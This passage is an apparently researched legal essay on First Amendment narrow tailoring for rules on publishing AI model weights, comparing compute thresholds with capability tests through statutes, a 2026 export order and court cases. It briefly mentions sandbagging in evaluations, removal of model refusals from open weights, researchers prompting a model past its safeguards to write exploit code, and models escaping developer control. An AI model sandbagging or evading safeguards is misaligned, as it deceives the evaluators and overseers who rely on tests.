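# Compute Thresholds and Capability Evaluations as Evidence of Narrow Tailoring in Rules on AI Model Weights

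## What narrow tailoring asks of a rule on releasing model weights

Under American constitutional law, narrow tailoring requires a government that restricts speech to show that the restriction closely matches its purpose. How close the match must be depends on the kind of restriction. Some proposed laws would stop developers from publishing dangerous AI models, and some lawyers argue that publishing a model is speech protected by the First Amendment. If they are right, a judge reviewing such a law will compare the models it restricts with the models that are actually dangerous.

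### Weights, open release and the two triggers

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make an AI model work. Anyone who has them can run and modify the model. The leading American developers have traditionally kept their weights private, running the models on their own servers and selling access over the internet (Vagle, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, 2026). An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. One example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026 (Stout, *Open Models, Closed Minds*, 2026).

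A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that it needed a license to export two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The department lifted the order on June 30, and Fable came back the next day (Steptoe, *The Weekly Inference*, 2026). A developer cannot recall every copy of published weights, because the copies sit on computers it does not control. People who hold copies can also train away the model's refusals. A rule on release therefore has to apply before the weights are published and rely on a prediction about what people could do with the model.

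Regulators need to predict a model's hazard, meaning its potential to help cause severe harm, rather than its size or general test scores. Nobody can determine hazard by inspecting the weights, so a law needs a proxy that officials can observe.

A rule could use a compute threshold, which covers a model once its training has used more than a set amount of computation. Computation is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. For example, a law might require a license to publish any model whose training took more than 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A rule could instead use a capability trigger, which covers a model once evaluations show that it can do a specified dangerous thing. In *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) imagine a test in which safety experts use creative prompting to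 try to make a model design a new biological weapon. The model fails if it designs one.

Compute is an imperfect stand-in for a model's danger because it measures what went into the model. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning better training methods that reach the same capability with less compute, can bring a hazardous model under the threshold. So can distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller or cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. A model can also exceed the threshold and be no help to a criminal.

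A capability test examines the model itself, but the testers' skill limits what it can reveal. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test draws out of a model and what skilled users could draw out later. Sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model or its developer, would widen that gap. Tests can also overstate the risk. Harm depends on uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. A model may answer hard questions about viruses but give a novice in a laboratory very little help.

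### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment question grew out of cases about computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department refused permission under its export rules. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with Bernstein. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code (the human-readable text of a program) to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The panel did not rule on object code, the ones and zeros that a machine executes. The court later withdrew the opinion, so it is not binding, but other appeals courts took up its reasoning on source code. In 2024 a group of civil-society organizations and academics cited these cases in warning the federal government that export controls on weights might violate the First Amendment.

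Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the analogy between source code and weights fails. Programmers read source code to learn what other programmers think. Nobody reads weights, which are gigabytes of numbers, and even a skilled engineer has to run the model or analyze it with heavy computation to learn anything about it. Weights mainly serve to instruct a machine. Rozenshtein also borrows an argument from the legal scholar Orin Kerr against treating everything informative as speech. A padlock is the best possible explanation of how that padlock works, and a bank robbery is the best possible explanation of how to rob a bank. If everything that conveys information about itself were speech, governments would have no conduct left to regulate.

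Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. Publishing weights carries a message when someone does it to protest AI regulation. A limit on weights could also violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, just as a ban on selling a video game would, even though players don't read the game's object code. Rozenshtein thinks this second exception matters little in practice, since most users work with models in the cloud and never need the weights.

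Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein also argue that because an automated process produces model weights and no human writes them, the weights fall outside the Supreme Court's definition of communicative conduct. That definition covers conduct intended to convey a particular message that viewers are likely to understand. They still think that a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government would be unconstitutional, and that models deserve some First Amendment protection as tools for expression, though less than speech itself. Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) argues that a model's outputs also belong in less protected categories.

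Paradis (2024) makes the opposing case in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. Paradis separates two things that are both called "code": an AI system's algorithms, which are instructions, and its weights, which are the data the algorithms operate on. In a language model, the weights encode a vast collection of human writing chosen by people. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give starkly different results from one trained on MSNBC's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media feeds, the Supreme Court treated the curation of other people's speech as expressive, even where algorithms carry it out at enormous scale. Paradis argues that the weights are "pure speech" because both the writing and its selection are speech. Nobody can read the weights in raw form, but Paradis considers this weak evidence against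 the claim, since nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either. The argument covers only language models and does not address others, such as models of protein folding.

Paradis compares a law aimed at the size of a language model to a law on the resolution of images, and would apply strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, to both. That would make a compute threshold difficult to defend. Paradis is less worried about laws aimed at hazardous capabilities, and writes that bans on AI systems that produce instructions for making illegal drugs, for example, "would have doctrinal support".

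Neither side's best-known argument settles whether weights are speech. The fact that people can't read weights cannot be decisive, as Rozenshtein's own video-game example shows. But the compact disc is also an imperfect comparison, because it stores a faithful copy of one recording, while the same weights can produce any number of contradictory texts. Paradis concedes this difference but denies that it matters under current doctrine. The editorial argument seems strongest against a law that tells developers which texts to train on, which a FLOP threshold does not do. Even for undoubted speech, the Supreme Court has applied a milder test to rules that don't depend on the message, such as a city's control of the volume at concerts. So even if weights are speech, not every limit on size would have to meet the strictest test.

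Writers in 2026 have taken both sides. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, call the dissemination of weights conduct, and compare their view to that of security researchers, who treat weights as valuable operational assets that someone might steal. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, defends protection for AI outputs on two grounds: the public's right to receive information from any source, and the developer's editorial control over training data and guardrails. Barthold does not argue about weights directly, but the first ground bears on them. He argues that a state may not evade the right to receive information by closing the channels that carry it, and downloadable weights are arguably such a channel. A government could reply that people may still query the model on its developer's servers. That reply is weaker for researchers who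 need to modify the model, and it fails if the developer offers no such service.

No court has decided whether model weights are speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, noted that the Supreme Court had never ruled on whether software or the outputs of language models are speech. In a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined in 2025 to treat a chatbot's words as protected at that stage of the case, and the parties later settled. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued over the Commerce Department's order of June 2026. Legion argued, among other things, that Fable and its outputs were "informational materials", which one federal sanctions statute exempts from control. It dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane (2026), the law firm that represented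 it. Even a judgment in that case would have concerned access to a model on Anthropic's servers and left open the question of publishing weights.

In late October 2026, Vagle still called the status of weights unclear and recommended building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. Mark and Scher think weights are probably unprotected, but they also tell lawmakers to plan for a high level of protection. A government that follows this advice has to know what the tests require.

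### The two tests, and where fit enters

Fit is how closely the models a rule covers match the models that are hazardous. A rule is underinclusive if it leaves out models that pose the danger it is aimed at, and overinclusive if it covers models that do not. Courts consider both problems, but are stricter about one than the other.

Intermediate scrutiny applies to content-neutral burdens on speech, those that do not depend on what anyone is saying. The government must show that:

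1. the rule furthers an important or substantial interest;
2. that interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression;
3. the rule does not burden substantially more speech than the interest requires.

A rule's fit matters to both the first and third elements of the test. A rule that misses most hazardous models may fail the first element, because it hardly furthers the government's interest. The third element concerns whether the rule restricts too much. The government has some leeway there, because it need not choose the least restrictive means available, as Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein point out. For rules on the time, place or manner of speech, courts also want the speaker to have other ways of communicating.

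Strict scrutiny applies to content-based limits, which single out speech for its subject or message. The government must show that:

1. its interest is compelling;
2. the rule serves that interest, without large gaps and without sweeping in speech that does no harm;
3. no less restrictive rule would serve the interest as well.

The second element is entirely about fit, and the third largely is. Gaps in fit matter more than under the milder test, partly because judges may take them as a sign that the government's real aim differs from its stated one. Still, Mark and Scher stress that the Supreme Court has said "narrowly tailored" does not mean "perfectly tailored". They think preventing AI-assisted biological weapons would probably count as a compelling interest, even though the harm is in the future, but that a court might find the loss of human control over AI too abstract.

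The choice of trigger may itself affect the level of scrutiny a court applies, and commentators disagree about how. A FLOP count does not depend on what a model says, so it looks content-neutral. A capability test often consists of reading the model's answers on a dangerous subject. Mark and Scher see "a legitimate chance" that a court would call mandatory tests of that kind content-based and apply strict scrutiny. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue that a rule against weights that enable mass killing regulates what the weights do, even if the weights produce words in the process. Paradis, as noted, is more suspicious of the size limit. A government that chooses the better-fitting trigger could therefore face stricter scrutiny.

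A licensing rule, which requires a developer to get permission before publishing, is a prior restraint because it limits speech before it occurs. Mark and Scher distinguish an outright ban on publication, which courts presume unconstitutional, from a licensing scheme, which can survive with four safeguards: clear standards for approval, prompt decisions, court review, and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. A content-neutral rule on time, place and manner does not need these safeguards. The need for clear standards favors compute thresholds, since a developer can count FLOP in advance. A capability trigger would need a published test and a passing score to be similarly clear.

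### An invented example with 100 models

An invented example makes the two kinds of error easier to compare. Developers want to publish the weights of 100 models, 10 hazardous and 90 harmless. A compute line covers 20 of the models, and 7 of those are hazardous. A capability test covers 9, and 6 of those are hazardous.

The compute line covers 20 models, 7 of them hazardous, so it misses 3 of the 10 hazardous models and wrongly covers 13 harmless ones. The capability test covers 9 models, 6 of them hazardous, so it misses 4 hazardous models and wrongly covers 3 harmless ones.

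| | Compute line | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | 20 | 9 |
| Hazardous models covered | 7 | 6 |
| Hazardous models missed (underinclusive) | 3 | 4 |
| Harmless models covered (overinclusive) | 13 | 3 |
| Share of the 10 hazardous models missed | 30% | 40% |
| Share of the 90 harmless models covered | 14.4% | 3.3% |

The capability test is more underinclusive than the compute line but much less overinclusive. Replacing it with the compute line would restrict one more hazardous model and ten more harmless ones.

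Lawyers would disagree about which models to use as the denominator. The government would defend the compute line by saying that it leaves about 86% of harmless models unrestricted. A challenger would count only the 20 restricted models and say that 13 of them, or 65%, are harmless. Under the capability test, 3 of the 9 restricted models, or 33%, are harmless. Both ways of counting are correct, but the challenger's is more relevant to the question of burden because it covers only the people the rule stops from publishing.

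The compute threshold has a fair chance of surviving intermediate scrutiny. It covers most of the hazardous models, so the dispute would be over whether its 13 unnecessary restrictions are substantially more than the government needed. Strict scrutiny would be harder to survive, because the challenger can point to the capability test as a less restrictive rule. The government can respond that the test serves its interest less well, since it catches 6 hazardous models and the threshold catches 7. The strength of that response depends on how dangerous the seventh model is. If it could help someone start a pandemic, missing it would be worse than a good deal of inconvenience, because nobody can recall the weights after release. If it is a borderline case, ten extra restrictions seem hard to justify.

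Narrow tailoring also depends on what a rule requires of the models it covers. The 13 harmless models are a serious objection to a compute line that forbids publication. If the rule only requires developers to test models above the line and report the results, their developers lose some time and money and can then publish.

The example leaves out the main difficulty of a real case, which is that the judge has no list of the ten hazardous models. The government would have to estimate the misses and the wrongful restrictions from its record, meaning the findings, studies and testimony it can point to when a court reviews the rule. An error in the record would also distort the comparison. If two of the three models that the capability test seemed to cover wrongly were in fact hazardous, there would be 12 hazardous models, and the test would have caught 8 of them.

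## Which triggers existing laws and orders use, and the reasons given for them

A court reviewing a limit on model weights would start with the text of the law and the reasons officials gave for it. American governments have so far written few rules that stop a developer from releasing a model. Most of their rules allow release if the developer publishes safety documents, reports incidents or shares test results.

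Constitutional law treats these disclosure duties differently from bans because they compel speech instead of blocking it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that a disclosure rule is more likely to survive a constitutional challenge if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the duty is not too burdensome. A compute threshold that is precise enough for a reporting duty may therefore be too crude for a ban on publication.

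### Compute lines

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations to American AI policy. The order was aimed at models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. It told the Commerce Department to define technical conditions for identifying these models. Until then, developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes. The reports covered training plans, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests, but the order did not stop anyone from releasing a model.

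The order set a separate threshold for biology models in an attempt to match the threshold to the hazard, since a small model that specializes in genomes might worry officials more than a large one that writes advertisements. But the order gave no reasons for either number, which would weaken a government's case if it relied on the order to defend a ban. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

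The same order asked for a study of open-weight models. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them, and did not rule out restricting them later. A challenger would quote that finding. The government could reply that models have become far more capable since.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to setting a compute threshold for model weights. It would have required a Commerce Department license to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open one. The department reasoned that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. A foreign company would thus have needed a license to receive a large model's weights privately, but not to download the same weights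 if the developer had published them. This distinction makes sense if the aim is to protect valuable private technology, but it is poor support for a claim that models above 10^26 operations are too dangerous to publish.

The department never enforced the rule. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule because the rule "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*).

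Three states have since adopted the 10^26 threshold: California in SB 53, New York in the RAISE Act and Illinois in SB 315. All three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. No state forbids a release merely because the model is large.

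In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, a federal bill. It borrows most of this structure, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with the state laws. The draft keeps the 10^26 threshold but applies only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue. It would also require large developers to hire a licensed outside auditor every six months.

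The European Union uses a lower threshold, 10^25, and presumes that a model above it poses systemic risk unless the developer can show otherwise. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using other evidence such as capability tests or the number of business users, and a panel of scientists can alert it to such models. Developers of designated models have to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

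| Rule | Compute line | Compute counted | Revenue test | How the line can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Training | None | Commerce Department sets new conditions |
| AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | 10^26 | Training | None | Commerce Department rulemaking; closed models weaker than the best open model are exempt |
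| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Training, later fine-tuning and other material changes | Over $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | A state agency recommends changes each year; the legislature decides |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Largely as in California | Over $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | State rulemaking |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Largely as in California | For the heavier duties only | Legislature can amend the act |
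| Great American AI Act (draft) | 10^26 | Training | Over $50 million for any duty | Yearly federal recommendations from 2028; Commerce Department rules |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, rebuttable | All training, including fine-tuning and making synthetic data | None | Commission can amend it |

The later American texts in this table largely copied the earlier ones, so their agreement on 10^26 adds little independent evidence if a government cites the table to show a consensus. The texts also agree only on which developers should file reports. None of these lawmakers had to decide whether publishing a model just above the threshold was more dangerous than publishing one just below it.

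The revenue tests would be even harder to carry over to a ban. They make sense for paperwork, because a small company may not have the staff to write a safety framework. But a release rule that exempted small companies would be underinclusive, because a developer's revenue doesn't affect how dangerous its model is to publish.

### An earlier limit that needed constant raising

The United States has used computing thresholds before. During the 1990s, exporters needed a license to sell computers above a certain processing speed to countries such as China and Russia, which might use them to design weapons. Speed was measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

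Ordinary commercial computers kept overtaking the limit, so without increases the rule would have covered more and more everyday business machines. In 1996 the limit for civilian buyers in these countries was 7,000 MTOPS. The government raised it to 12,300 in 1999, 20,000 and then 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002, a 27-fold increase in six years.

Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported a different fault with the limit in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000). The limit applied to individual machines, but a buyer could link several slower, unrestricted computers into a cluster that exceeded it. Raising the limit made this easier because each machine in the cluster could then be faster.

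A compute threshold for AI models has the same problem, because one number cannot correct both of its errors. As chips get cheaper, more harmless models cross the threshold, and raising it would spare them. But better training methods let hazardous models stay under it, which is a reason to lower it. How quickly each error grows depends on how well compute predicts capability.

The export limits on computers also show that a government can update a threshold promptly and still fail to explain the new one. Congress required the president to justify each increase and then wait before it took effect, at first for 180 days. GAO's review of the justification for the 2002 increase, *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002), found that the administration had not adequately assessed what foreign militaries could do with the newly unrestricted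 machines. The limits survived such criticism because they covered the sale of machines, so the government did not have to show that they were narrowly tailored. If weights are speech, the government would have to show that a compute threshold is narrowly tailored.

### SB 1047 and its veto

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, combined a size threshold with a judgment about hazard. Its final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, along with some expensive modifications of them. A developer could not release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. The threshold therefore only determined which developers had to assess the danger, and they could still release a large model that posed no unreasonable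 risk.

Some versions of the bill also covered models with capabilities similar to those of models above the compute threshold, according to Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*. That wording would have covered an efficiently trained model that matched a larger one. It would also have been less clear, because developers would have needed to know which tests to use and how close a match counted as similar.

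Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, criticizing it as both too narrow and too broad. He warned that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. A central question for Newsom was whether to regulate by cost and computation or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors".

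Newsom's criticism would be very useful to someone challenging a compute threshold, but it has limits as evidence. He gave no data on how many dangerous models the threshold would miss, and his criticism applies less well to a bill that used size only as a first step. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold. The two decisions are compatible if a rough threshold is acceptable for disclosure but not for the heavier duties in SB 1047.

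Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, responded to the veto by defending compute as a filter. It argued that without the filter, regulators would have to run expensive tests on every new model, including thousands that plainly pose no danger, and that start-ups would suffer most. The newsletter proposed testing all models above a compute threshold and restricting only those found to be dangerous. It conceded that this could miss some dangerous models below the threshold. In First Amendment terms, the filter reduces the burden on harmless models but is somewhat underinclusive, which may be a good tradeoff under intermediate scrutiny.

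### What the California report says about each type of threshold

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on regulating advanced AI. Bommasani and colleagues published their answer in June 2025. They recommend choosing a threshold that fits the rule's purpose. To discourage the misuse of dangerous capabilities, for instance, a government might classify models by their results on tests of those capabilities. They then compare four types of threshold.

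Thresholds based on **properties of the developer**, such as its number of employees, can spare small companies from paperwork. But small companies can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. These thresholds can also cover a huge firm from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. The group considers general thresholds of this kind undesirable.

**The cost of the model**, including its training compute, is easier to work with. Methods for counting compute are fairly well established, developers can estimate the total before training, and data center operators may be able to check it. But the amount of compute varies greatly between types of model, such as image and language models, and a compute threshold needs frequent updates as algorithms improve. Compute also doesn't reflect how people distribute and use a model, which limits its value as a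 measure of risk. Some newer methods improve a model's results by using more compute when it answers a question, which a count of training compute misses. Distillation and synthetic data make the accounting harder still. The group advises against using training compute alone and recommends treating it at most as a quick first filter.

**Properties of the model itself**, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, relate more directly to the aim of preventing misuse. Outsiders can also repeat a test to check the developer's result. Deciding which tests to trust is difficult, but the group hoped that government testing institutes and the thresholds in developers' own safety frameworks would lead to some agreement.

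**The model's impact**, such as its number of users, suits rules about widespread harm. Impact becomes known only after release, and the developer of an open-weight model may never learn it, because people run their copies on computers the developer does not control.

The group also compares when each quantity becomes known. Compute has an advantage for rules on how developers train their models, because developers know early on whether the rules will apply to them. The advantage is smaller for a rule on publishing weights, because by the time a developer wants to publish, the model exists and can be tested. A developer might still spend a lot on a model and then learn from the tests that it may not release the weights. But the test results would come in time to prevent the harm, whereas a count of users would come too late.

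The report bases its advice on a review of research and policy in other fields, and it includes no count of the hazardous models that any threshold would cover. In court, it would be most useful as an official warning, because a California government that banned releases based on compute alone would be acting against advice its own governor had requested.

### The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

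The Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026 responded to what a model could do and took effect without a published test. Although it concerned access to Anthropic's servers rather than published weights, it is the best American example of how officials have justified restricting a model for its capabilities.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds that the department cited in its letter to Anthropic: a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach foreign military-intelligence services. According to Harvard Law Review, that regulation applies only to certain countries, including China and Russia, yet the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The department did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence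 uses the models made possible.

The government did not at first publish the order or its reasons. The letter became public four days later, when Bloomberg printed it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood from conversations that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards.

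Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and found that many weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

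If Anthropic is right, the order was seriously underinclusive because it switched off two models for a behavior that at least eight others could match. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check the claim.

The government had a stronger argument than the one in its letter. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, and Fable has stronger safeguards. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model. A small gap in Fable's safeguards might therefore be a sign of a larger one, even if the first output it let through was harmless. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide license requirement on these grounds unprecedented, but accepts that the reported capabilities gave the government's fear a factual basis. A court applying heightened scrutiny would ask whether the government had set out that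 reasoning and supported it with evidence. The letter did neither, and the company had to guess what the concern was.

The end of the dispute did not supply a standard either. On June 26 the department allowed some trusted organizations to use Mythos again. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, and promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. When the department lifted the controls on June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Fortune (2026) reported. Another developer could not tell from that explanation what its model must or must not be able to do.

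The same remedy would not work for open weights, because the classifier is separate from the model and anyone with the weights could run the model without it. A test for a release rule would have to measure what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards. For Anthropic's models, the test would have to measure the capabilities of Mythos, even if Anthropic proposed to publish Fable.

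Ten days before the order, President Trump signed another that set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. The review applies to "covered frontier models", a term the earlier order doesn't define, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes. Agencies decide which models qualify through classified tests of the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). Developers who take part can give the government access for up to 30 days. The earlier order expressly creates no licensing requirement, but HSF Kramer, another law firm, doubts that the review is truly voluntary when the government can follow it with export controls.

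Classified tests may be sensible for security, since publishing the questions could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But they would be awkward as the trigger for a ban on publishing model weights, because a developer could not tell in advance whether its model would fail, and a challenger would struggle to show that the test wrongly covers harmless models. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control that applies to every developer.

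### Federal bills that would let the government block a release

Congress has considered several ways to give the government that power by statute. An early proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with large amounts of compute. According to a summary by ObjectSecurity, a security company, developers could not deploy such a model without meeting the program's obligations, and those who did would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Even a harmless model above the compute threshold would have to go through the program before anyone could use it, and the burden would depend on how long the tests take.

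The proposals of late 2026 put more weight on danger. In September, Senate negotiators discussed a bill that would let the federal government block certain models judged unsafe and would allow challenges to those decisions in federal court. They had not published a text, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities.

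Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated and Politico obtained in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would report any such danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

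This standard would cover few harmless models, which is an advantage under the First Amendment. But it would probably miss some hazardous ones, because "imminent" fits published weights badly. A criminal might download a model today and need a year to build a weapon with its help, so the danger on the day of release would be serious and irreversible but arguably not imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic said after the criticism that it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

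By early December there were three more serious proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to organize tests of advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in how they treat a model that nobody has yet found dangerous.

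The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of any advanced model, harmless or hazardous, so its burden on speech would depend largely on how "advanced" is defined. Because the Act would create a licensing scheme, it would also need the safeguards that courts require for prior restraints.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act describe a narrower power. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office, Representative Sara Jacobs calls it "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Developers could release most harmless models without waiting for permission. For open weights, though, the government would have to find the danger and act before publication, which requires testing before release. The bill would still need a rule for deciding which models to test.

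## How courts have judged rules that rely on an imperfect proxy

Legislatures often regulate something easy to measure because they cannot measure the danger itself. To keep children away from online pornography, Texas requires a commercial website to check that its visitors are adults if more than a third of its material is sexual and harmful to minors. This threshold is crude, since a child can also find such material on a site where it makes up a tenth of the content. The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the law by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025).

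No court has ruled yet on model weights, so cases like this are the best guide to how imperfect a proxy a judge would accept. That depends heavily on the level of scrutiny, but also on the government's evidence and on what happens to people the rule covers unnecessarily. Under the Texas law, for example, adults who visit a covered site have to prove their age but can then watch what they like.

### Evidence that the harm is real

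In 1992 Congress passed "must-carry" rules that required cable systems to carry local broadcast stations. It worried that cable companies would otherwise drop these stations, which competed with them for advertising, and that many stations would then shrink or close. A system with more than 12 channels and more than 300 subscribers had to set aside up to a third of its channels for local commercial stations that asked to be carried. Congress used being a local broadcaster as a proxy for being at risk, so stations did not have to prove individually that they were in trouble.

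The cable companies sued. In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court decided that the rules were content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny, but it sent the case back to the lower court for more evidence. Four justices wrote that the government had to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rules would relieve them directly and materially. Although Congress had held three years of hearings and written its conclusions into the statute, these justices still wanted proof that local broadcasting was in genuine jeopardy.

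The parties gathered evidence for another 18 months and produced a record of tens of thousands of pages. In 1997 the Court upheld the rules by five votes to four (opinion available on FindLaw). The record showed that the ten largest cable companies raised their share of subscribers from about 42% in 1985 to nearly 54% in 1989, which gave them more power over broadcasters. Dozens of broadcasters described bankruptcies, cutbacks or lost revenue after cable companies dropped them or moved them to worse channels.

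The challengers also had good evidence. Only 31 stations had closed during the years without must-carry rules, one of them after a tornado destroyed its transmitter, and 263 new ones had opened. The majority replied that growth in the number of stations had slowed from 4.5% in 1986 to 1.7% by 1992, and that broadcasters' advertising revenue had fallen by 11% in real terms between 1986 and 1991. It accepted that something else, such as a recession, might explain these figures, but left Congress to choose between the explanations. The Court asked only whether Congress had drawn a reasonable conclusion from substantial evidence, not whether the conclusion was correct.

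A government can therefore win on disputed evidence if it has a good deal of it. The majority also let Congress act before the full harm had occurred and rely on testimony from companies with a stake in the outcome. It declined to require the detail that the dissenting justices wanted, such as which of the dropped stations would still qualify for protection. It also used evidence from after the law passed to confirm that Congress had been reasonable, so a record need not be complete at enactment.

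The majority wrote that courts should defer more to Congress's judgments than to those of an administrative agency. Courts might therefore review a threshold more strictly if an agency set it by regulation than if Congress enacted the same one, although they also give weight to the executive branch's judgment on national security.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* in January 2025, when it upheld a law as applied to TikTok even though the harm was still only a prediction. The law barred companies from distributing TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control of it. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand its users' data because China had better ways of getting such information. The Court did not require proof that China had ever used the app to get Americans' data. It thought it reasonable to infer that China might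 do so, because the record showed that Chinese law can force companies to hand over data, that TikTok collected a great deal of it from 170 million American users, and that China had spent years building up data on Americans.

TikTok barely disputed that it could supply the data, and the argument was over what China would do. With model weights, what a model can do may be in doubt, so the case would be less help to a government that could not show it.

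The justices also decided the case on the public record, without considering the government's classified evidence. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, welcomed this because a party needs a chance to disprove the evidence against it. The government might likewise have to defend a rule on AI model weights without relying on classified tests of the models.

The ruling has limits as a precedent. The Court stressed the ruling's "inherent narrowness" and issued it two weeks after the parties finished their briefs. It also assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied.

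Disputed evidence carries much less weight under strict scrutiny. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a law that singled out sellers of video games because the state's studies were ambiguous and the law had serious gaps. The second *Turner* ruling gave legislatures some freedom to interpret mixed evidence, but in *Brown* the Court held the ambiguity against the state. If a court treated a capability trigger as content-based, the government would need evidence strong enough to satisfy strict scrutiny.

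### Where to draw a numerical line

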